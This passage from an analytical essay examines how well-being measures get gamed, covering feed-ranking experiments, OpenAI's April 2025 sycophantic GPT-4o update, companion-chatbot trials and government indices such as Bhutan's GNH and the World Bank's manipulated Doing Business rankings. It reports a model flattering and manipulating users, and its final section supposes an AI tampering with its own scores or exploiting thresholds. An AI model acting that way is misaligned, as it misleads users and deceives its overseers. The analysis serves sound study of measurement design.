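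In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions." According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a comparison group kept on the old one for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, negative comparisons with other people fell by 2%, but well-being didn't change measurably.

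Even large changes to a feed usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. This could mean feeds have little effect on happiness, or that the effects are concentrated in a few people, since a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. The experiments also compare individual users, so they miss any effect a ranking change has on what everyone posts.

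Short tests can get the direction of an effect wrong. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook removed several quality signals for some users, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that judged either change after two weeks would probably have made the wrong choice, even by the standard of keeping people on the platform.

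Some of these results are public only because they were leaked. Outsiders can't tell how many unfavorable tests remain private, so a run of successful published experiments is weak evidence that adding surveys usually works.

### Audits from outside

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter's algorithm without needing the company's cooperation. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which had come from the algorithm.

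Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

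Participants reported feeling 0.12 standard deviations happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. A single question about happiness would have missed these negative effects. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that good moods bring users back.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences from the ten or so tweets that each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry than those in the engagement feed and made people happier. But the feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side barely changed. The researchers point out that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real feed might do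 better. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and people didn't see more from their own side.

A later study suggests that the problem persisted. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people engage more with posts they disagree with. The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's stated values, but warn that this could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

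### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers combine signals during training. OpenAI scores each practice response on measures that include whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The choice of signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

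The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which it said had been "holding sycophancy in check."

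This can happen even if no one reduces the weight of the primary signal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each shift the total by 0.08 points toward the flattering reply. Someone who tests each change alone will find that the candid reply still scores 0.12 higher, but with all three in place the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher. Adding a measure with independent errors would usually make the total more accurate, but these changes all seem to have pushed it toward the error that the primary signal had been correcting.

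The checks before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests of the model's behavior looked good. Trials with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the model. The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the model.

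Afterward OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it would help less if users came to depend on the flattery, since they might keep reporting satisfaction for months.

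This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company gave no weights or measurements that would let outsiders check how much the thumbs signal contributed. It is still plausible, because language models trained on simulated users' feedback have also learned to manipulate those users.

### Companions: what random assignment shows

The best test of whether short-term appeal turns into lasting benefit is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest told jokes, claimed feelings and showed interest in befriending the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

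The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. The first six rows use 100-point scales and the last two use standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
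| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

A company that averaged engagement, ratings and mood would choose the warmer versions. Adding emotional health to the average would shrink their lead but not reverse it. The minimum rule would work better because the warmer versions would gain almost nothing under it until emotional health also improved.

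Liking and wanting also diverged over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Random variation would put some people in that group anyway, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

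People found a moderately warm version most appealing, and the warmest put them off. The moderate version also produced the most attachment, so developers who tune a chatbot to users' ratings would tend to end up near the version that most encourages attachment. The trial also randomized the topic of conversation. People who discussed personal and emotional matters initially found the conversations more engaging than those who discussed politics, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

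*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, which assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. For a given amount of use, people given either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those given text. This comparison is less reliable than a simple comparison of the groups because the voices changed how long people used ChatGPT.

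Both trials compared kinds of chatbot, and neither randomly assigned anyone to go without AI for the month, so they can't establish whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a fellow human, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. College students assigned a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks also reported better well-being than students who weren't, so a companion designed to help may do so even if warmth alone doesn't.

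### Companions: what correlations add

Heavy users seem to fare worse, but they chose how much to use the product, so heavy use may not be the cause. In the 28-day trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. The companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers on more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users would barely reflect changes in this group's well-being.

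*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas, for about a year. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the follow-up reported spending less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The estimated effects were small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in that same survey, so chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have turned to chatbots.

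The measures can also conflict for the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of companion users as "satisfied dependents," who reported less loneliness than others but more problematic use. They would do well on a score based on satisfaction and loneliness. Adding a measure of dependence would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for less loneliness.

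### A guideline for using several measures

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a guideline for developers of AI that responds to emotions, makes the clearest case for using many measures. It argues that no single measure of well-being is perfect but many are adequate, so developers should use several that complement each other and make sure that improving one doesn't worsen the others. It also recommends preserving the variety of people's emotions, since someone watching a horror film may want to be frightened, and running experiments to find out whether a product causes the changes its developers see.

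The guideline also ranks the measures, with current emotions and expressive behavior in the top tier, life satisfaction in the second, and physiology and satisfaction with the product in the third. It gives tobacco as an example of a product that can satisfy its users without being good for them. Under the guideline, developers of a high-risk product with more than a million daily users should track at least four measures in 10,000 randomly chosen users every day.

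The rule against trading one measure for another resembles the threshold rule, and it would stop a company from raising engagement by making users lonelier. But the rule has to allow for chance variation. If a change has no effect and the four measures are independent, at least one will show a fall 94% of the time. Acting only on falls large enough to occur by chance 5% of the time on each measure would cut false alarms to 19%. However, if the company split the 10,000 users evenly between the old and new versions, and the new one lowered well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, it would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time on any one day. Ten days of fresh samples would raise that to 94%, as long as the harm had already appeared.

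The rule also depends on what the company decides to measure. The GPT-4o update might well have passed, because nobody was measuring sycophancy and OpenAI's other measures looked good. Emotional and social health didn't fall with the warmer chatbots in Kirk's trial, so they would also pass unless the developer counted sadness at the end of a conversation as a harm.

The guideline lists the organization as its author and cites no test of whether products that follow it make people happier. A company could run such a test by randomly assigning some users to a version that had to satisfy the rule and others to one tuned only for engagement, then comparing the groups months later on measures that neither version had used. The Hume Initiative also asks the makers of the largest products to give the public access to anonymized results, which would let outsiders see which measures fell as well as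 which rose.

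## Composite well-being indices used as government targets

A composite index combines several indicators into one number using a fixed formula. While companies can keep their formulas secret and change them every few weeks, governments and international bodies have published the formulas for their well-being indices for decades. Some of these indices have influenced policy, so they offer evidence of how well a combination of measures tracks well-being when powerful people want a high score.

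### How designers build an index

The first step is to choose the indicators, usually based on what data already exist. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the best-known index, the Human Development Index (HDI), in 1990. It covers longevity, education and income. *Measuring the Essence of the Good Life* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that these were among the few important variables that many countries then measured in reasonably comparable ways.

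Because indicators come in years, dollars and percentages, the designers then put them on a common scale. A typical method sets a lowest and a highest value and calculates

(value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A country with a life expectancy of 72 years scores 0.80 if the limits for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, and 0.87 if the upper limit is 80 instead.

A composite index also needs a weight for each measure. GDP takes its weights from market prices, but friendship and freedom from anxiety have no price. The HDI weights its three dimensions equally, which Benjamin and colleagues call arbitrary. They propose getting the weights from the public. They asked American adults to choose between pairs of national policies that would improve some of 136 aspects of life and worsen others, then used the choices to estimate how much each aspect mattered. Freedom from corruption, injustice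 and abuse of power mattered most, and they set its weight at 1.00. Health got 0.74, feeling happy 0.59, long life 0.49, life satisfaction 0.46, average income 0.44 and not feeling anxious 0.23. The sample was not representative, so these weights are more useful as an illustration of the method than as estimates for the country.

In this approach, each person's index is the sum of their ratings multiplied by the weights:

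index = *w*₁ × rating₁ + *w*₂ × rating₂ + …

A longer list of aspects of well-being is less likely to omit something important but more likely to count something twice. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, had collected more than 2,000 possible aspects. If the list includes both "how much you like your life" and "how much you enjoy your life", and people take them to mean the same thing, one improvement counts twice. They also suspect that when the parts of an aspect are weighted separately, their weights add up to more than the weight of the whole aspect. If so, a health ministry might be able to make health count for more just by splitting it into several indicators.

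The last step is to combine the indicators, and sometimes also different people's scores. If half a country scores 10 out of 100 and the other half scores 90, the average is 50, the same as if everyone scored 50. Benjamin and colleagues would adjust the formula so that the unequal country scores lower. A geometric mean, for example, would give it a score of 30.

### The Human Development Index in 2010

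Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary average of its three components. That year UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 and a geometric mean of about 0.62, so a weak component now lowers the index more. Improving the weakest component also raises the index most. Under the ordinary average, raising any component by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the index. Under the geometric mean, raising the 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.063, while raising a 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.022.

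UNDP changed the formula for the Human Development Index (HDI) to stop treating its three dimensions as perfect substitutes. The change barely altered the order of countries, but Easterly and Freschi argued that it made Africa look much worse than it should. In *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, a post on the blog of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a defender of the change replied that people should judge a method by its principles and not by which region looks worse. Another critic responded in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), agreeing that perfect substitution was dubious but pointing out that the new formula by itself considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

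The formula also implies some odd trade-offs. In a country with a health score of 0.9 and an income score of 0.3, a small gain in the income score counts three times as much as an equal gain in the health score. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the geometric mean changed such trade-offs more than any other part of the 2010 revision. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, still defends some limit on substitution, because balanced development matters for societies as well as individuals.

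The geometric mean, a compromise between the average and the minimum rule, is a partial defense against gaming. If officials inflate the literacy component by 0.1 by loosening the definition of literacy, this raises the index less than it would under the ordinary average when literacy is already strong, but nearly twice as much when literacy is the weak component. Under the ordinary average, a country could also move up the ranking by lobbying for a different upper limit on a scale. The geometric mean prevents this because changing the limit multiplies every country's score by the same factor.

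### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan's fourth king coined the term "Gross National Happiness" (GNH) in the 1970s, and the country later built an index around it. The index has 33 indicators, with two to four in each of nine domains: psychological well-being, health, time use, education, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. Some indicators measure feelings, such as calmness and jealousy. Others measure household conditions, such as how many people share a room and how far they walk to a clinic. A few reflect Bhutan's own idea of a good life, including prayer, weaving and other crafts, and Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette.

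*GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*, by the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, gives the GNH index's method and results. For the 2022 index, interviewers asked 11,052 people 152 questions, reaching 96.6% of the sample. The index applies two kinds of threshold, which Alkire (2022) calls sufficiency thresholds and the happiness gradient. A sufficiency threshold sets how much of each indicator is enough for one person, and anything above that adds nothing to the index. The gradient sorts people by the share of conditions in which they have enough.

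| Group | Share of conditions met | Population in 2015 | Population in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy | 77–100% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Extensively happy | 66–76% | 35.0% | 38.6% |
| Narrowly happy | 50–65% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| Unhappy | 0–49% | 8.8% | 6.4% |

The formula counts the top two groups as happy and everyone else as "not yet happy":

GNH = share who are happy + (share not yet happy × their average sufficiency)

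In 2022 this came to 0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781, up from 0.756 in 2015. About four fifths of the rise came from the larger share of people above the 66% line, and the rest from slightly higher sufficiency among those below it.

The sufficiency thresholds protect against extremal Goodhart because an optimizer gains nothing by pushing someone's positive emotions far beyond the ordinary range. But a person's contribution to the index jumps at the 66% line. Someone who meets 65% of the conditions adds 0.65 to the national total, while someone who meets 66% adds a full 1. Moving 1% of the population from 65% to 66% would raise the index by about 0.0035. To get the same rise from the unhappy group, the government would have to raise every unhappy person's sufficiency by more than five percentage points. A government that cared only about the index would therefore neglect the people who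 are worst off, even though the index gives them their own category.

The results can also be reported in more than one way. Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6% of Bhutanese were happy, a figure that includes the narrowly happy. Under the index's own formula, 48.1% were happy. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a single number makes it harder for officials to pick whichever statistic looks best, but this safeguard works only if the public hears the same number every time.

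It is hard to tell from the total whether people felt better. According to the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), the index rose mainly because of improvements in housing, income, schooling, services and literacy, though positive emotions also improved. Mental health, healthy days, and cultural and political participation all got worse, partly because of the pandemic. Someone who thinks of happiness as a feeling would want to see the emotional indicators separately before concluding that happiness had risen.

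### Screening policies for happiness

Bhutan updates the index only every few years, so it has used a separate test for individual policies. In the version described in slides by the Gross National Happiness Commission, the government's planning body, raters score a proposal on 26 indicators. For stress, a policy gets 1 if it will raise stress, 2 if the effect is unknown, 3 if there will be no appreciable effect and 4 if it will reduce stress. A policy that is neutral on every indicator scores 78 out of 104, and a proposal has to score more than that to pass. The commission recommended a diverse group of at least 10 to 15 raters, and both the ministry and the commission scored the policy.

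The commission gives the example of a renewable energy policy, which the ministry scored at 86.46 points and the commission at 83.40. Both found it weak on equity, corruption, equality before the courts, gender equality and stress, scoring it below 3 on each, but it passed because it did well on other indicators. A rule requiring at least 3 on every indicator would have stopped it.

A later version has 22 variables and a pass mark of 66. Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process* explains that a policy should ideally score at least 3 on each variable, and that one with a good total but some weak scores gets recommendations for fixing them. But if the scale still runs from 1 to 4, a policy that harms people on seven variables and helps them on the other fifteen would total 67 and pass.

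The test scores predictions, which are easy to inflate. A ministry whose policy deserves 76 points under the original version can get it through by raising three scores from 3 to 4. Scoring "unknown" below "no effect" seems cautious, like the penalties for uncertainty in machine learning, but it also gives unsure raters a reason to predict no effect. Bhutan had some protection against this. The Centre for Bhutan Studies' *GNH Screening Tool* asked evaluators to justify their scores where relevant, and the commission's separate scoring provided a second opinion. In the energy case, the ministry's score was three points higher than the commission's, but one case can't show a pattern.

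Politicians could also skip the test. The Bhutanese's *Doing away with GNHC is fine but planning and policy vetting should* quotes a source who says the cabinet never overturned a policy that had gone through the commission. The same source names two policies that had not gone through it, a regional transport agreement that failed to pass parliament and a lower school starting age. The lower starting age went ahead after pressure from some urban parents, although a government survey found only about 20% of parents wanted to send their children early. Even when a policy followed the procedure, the Gross National Happiness Commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation* left the final decision to the cabinet.

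The government dissolved the commission in October 2022 and split its divisions between the cabinet and the finance ministry (Passang, 2022, *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves*). The prime minister said that a committee of senior civil servants would take over the vetting. Business Bhutan describes the screening tool as still part of the process but mentions reports that the procedure has been hard to follow since the commission closed.

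### Targets and displays

An index invites gaming only if something depends on it. The table compares five measures by what a high score brings.

| Measure | Who produces it | What a high score brings |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | UNDP | A better published rank |
| UK well-being questions | National statistics office | Better published figures |
| GNH index | Bhutanese government research center | Evidence that policy is working |
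| GNH screening tool | Ministry and commission | The policy moves forward |
| Doing Business index | World Bank | A better rank, which governments lobbied for |

The first two indices are mostly used for display. The HDI is also slow. In December 2021 its latest figures were from 2019, so no minister could use it to judge the previous year's decisions. In the UK, the statistics office asks people about life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether what they do feels worthwhile. Some members of parliament want to go further and make a national well-being score a "guiding star" for policy, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*. Benjamin's group has been testing new measures with government agencies in New Zealand and Israel.

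The GNH index is somewhere between a measure and a target. The OECD's *Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index* describes it as an incentive for government, charities and businesses, but no budget or salary is automatically tied to the score. The screening tool comes closest to a target, but it scores a forecast rather than anyone's happiness.

None of the official summaries of the GNH index mentions coached respondents or altered data. This is weak evidence that neither occurred, because the organizations that run an index are unlikely to publicize its failures. A well-documented case of a composite under pressure comes from an index unrelated to happiness.

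### What happened to Doing Business

Doing Business was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It combined many indicators, including the time needed to start a business and to pay taxes. The Bank published the law firm WilmerHale's *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

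China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. In October 2017, the draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. At the time, the Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital.

According to Machen and colleagues, senior staff considered three ways to raise China's rank. The first was to add data from Hong Kong, which would have lifted China to 70th, but management rejected that for political reasons. The second was to use only the better result from Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. That would have raised the scores of comparable countries too, so it wouldn't have helped. Finally, a small group looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question"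 and that they could change with the "least damage" to other countries' figures. One concerned a law on secured loans that existed only in China and on which experts disagreed. The group changed three data points, which raised China's score by almost one point and its rank to 78th, the same as the year before.

Two years later, a draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. The investigators found that a senior official told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the recorded time to comply with a new tax.

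The investigators concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had a direct role in the Chinese case. In a statement quoted by Niepelt in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her. The investigators stressed that they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of improper conduct. An earlier review by the Bank had found irregularities in both editions, and the World Bank (2021) ended the series in September 2021.

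Having many indicators gave little protection because the same team controlled all of them. The team could search the whole table for the easiest changes, and a table with more rows is more likely to have a few that are debatable. The indicators' errors may have been nearly independent in an ordinary year, but the office that edited the spreadsheet was a common cause, like the brain state that moves a rating, a smile and a pulse together.

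The episode also shows a conflict of interest that an AI developer could easily reproduce. The Bank sold advice to governments, some of it on how to improve the conditions that the index measured. After Saudi Arabia's disappointing result in the 2019 edition, Bank staff made a significant effort to include Doing Business in the country's advisory contracts. Such advice can lead to real reforms, but an organization that scores its clients and also sells them advice on improving their scores has a reason to want those scores to rise.

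### One question or many

The most direct dispute about combining happiness measures in public policy is between Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard and the economist John Helliwell, who now disagree about whether one question is enough. Both contributed to *Current recommendations on the selection of measures for well-being* (VanderWeele, Trudel-Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020).

VanderWeele and Byron Johnson, who set out lessons from a global survey in *Why we need to measure people's well-being* (2025), favor a composite of several dimensions of flourishing. Helliwell and the other editors of the World Happiness Report defend a single question, in which people place their life on a ladder from 0 to 10. The reply by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, argues that most parts of such a composite, including health, finances, relationships and religiosity,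 are causes of well-being and not well-being itself. A single question is also cheap and easy to compare across countries, and it keeps the outcome separate from the factors that explain it.

That last advantage is important for research because if an index already contains income, a finding that richer people score higher on it is partly true by construction. But the single question leaves respondents to decide what a good life is. *Between Thickness and Comparability*, a philosophical critique of the World Happiness Report, objects that this hides disagreements about values that the public should be able to debate. It proposes adding a few explicitly chosen dimensions and publishing them side by side, though this would reduce comparability to some extent.

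The two sides mostly disagree about what well-being is, but the best measure may be different once someone is trying to raise the score. Lowering people's expectations would work well against the ladder question, because people answer it by judging their lives against their own standards. It would do little to an index like Bhutan's, which also counts conditions such as the distance to a clinic. However, a government with a 33-part index can focus on the indicators that are easiest to improve, for example by building toilets while neglecting loneliness, whereas the ladder has no components to choose between. The government could also lobby for different weights or definitions, since an index has far more of these than the ladder does.

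Either kind of survey is open to selective sampling, and the response rate matters more here than the number of questions. The ladder scores in the World Happiness Report come from the Gallup World Poll. Benjamin and colleagues cite median response rates of 14% in rich countries and 69% in poorer ones. Suppose half of a rich country's people would answer 8 and the other half 4, so the true average is 6. If 16% of the first group and 12% of the second respond, the survey average is 6.3. With Bhutan's 96.6% response rate, the survey average would be at most 6.1, even if everyone who didn't respond would have answered 4.

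It also matters who collects the answers. Gallup has no obvious stake in whether a given country scores well, whereas Bhutan's index comes from a research center within its own government. A ladder question run by a ministry before an election would probably be easier to corrupt than a composite run by outsiders.

A government could steer policy by the composite and reserve the ladder question as a check, asked by an independent pollster. If the composite rose for several years and ladder scores didn't, officials would have to explain why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as rising expectations. But the check would lose much of its value if ministers' careers also came to depend on it.

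Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball favor a composite in principle but are wary of using any current measure as a government target. In a passage quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, they agree that a measure can be useful without being perfect, but worry that "fetishizing an imperfect measure could be damaging," and cite the obsession with GDP as proof. Goodhart's law describes this danger. Benjamin hopes such measures will eventually be useful supplements with well-understood limits, but wants more basic research first.

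Their own project could still create the pressure they worry about. In the IMF's *Miles Kimball on Measuring National Well-Being*, Kimball says the index would also be used to grade governments. Their 2017 paper lists weaknesses that a graded government could exploit, such as people's tendency to give socially desirable answers and to change how they use a scale over time. For the second problem, the researchers suggest checks such as repeating the same vignettes in each survey and comparing reports with bodily measurements where possible. They designed these checks to detect unintended changes in how people use the scale, and a government that knew about them could try to influence answers to the vignettes too.

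### From governments to machines

A government gets few chances to learn how to raise a happiness index. Bhutan has published three comparable results since 2010, with a pandemic between the last two. A chatbot that asks a user for one rating a day collects more results than that from one person in a week. It can try a different approach each time and keep whatever raises the rating, so it might find in a month a weakness in the measure that no official would find in a career.

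Governments also need other people's help to cheat. Changing China's three data points involved managers, advisers and a team of analysts. Someone eventually reported irregularities internally, but not until June 2020, nearly three years after the 2018 edition came out. An AI system that makes small adjustments in millions of private conversations may have no uneasy colleague to report it. Its developers can keep complete logs, which is an advantage over a ministry, but the logs only help if someone knows what to look for.

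The most important difference is that a government can't easily change how 11,000 survey respondents feel on the day of the interview, though it can build clinics, run campaigns and influence what people expect from life. A system that talks to each of them every day might be able to, and one that controlled a drug or an electrode certainly could. So even if a national index showed no Goodhart effects, that would be little evidence of how the same formula would perform as the goal of such a system.

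The failures carry over to machines better than the successes do, because they didn't depend on any special power. A machine with write access to its own scores could alter them as the World Bank's staff did, and much faster. Thresholds like Bhutan's 66% line would give it the same incentive they might give a minister, to focus on people just below the line. It could also neglect a weak component if the total score was still high enough, or avoid putting a decision through the test.

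Designers can also copy some of the remedies. They can keep the data tables out of the optimizer's reach, have someone without a stake collect the answers, and stop rewarding gains in a component once it reaches a sufficient level. But these remedies protect the record of people's answers, not the people themselves. The World Bank's reviewers could compare the published figures with the earlier ones and see that China had been 85th. If a system has changed the people who give the answers, every entry in the table may be accurate, and reviewers would have no earlier version to restore.
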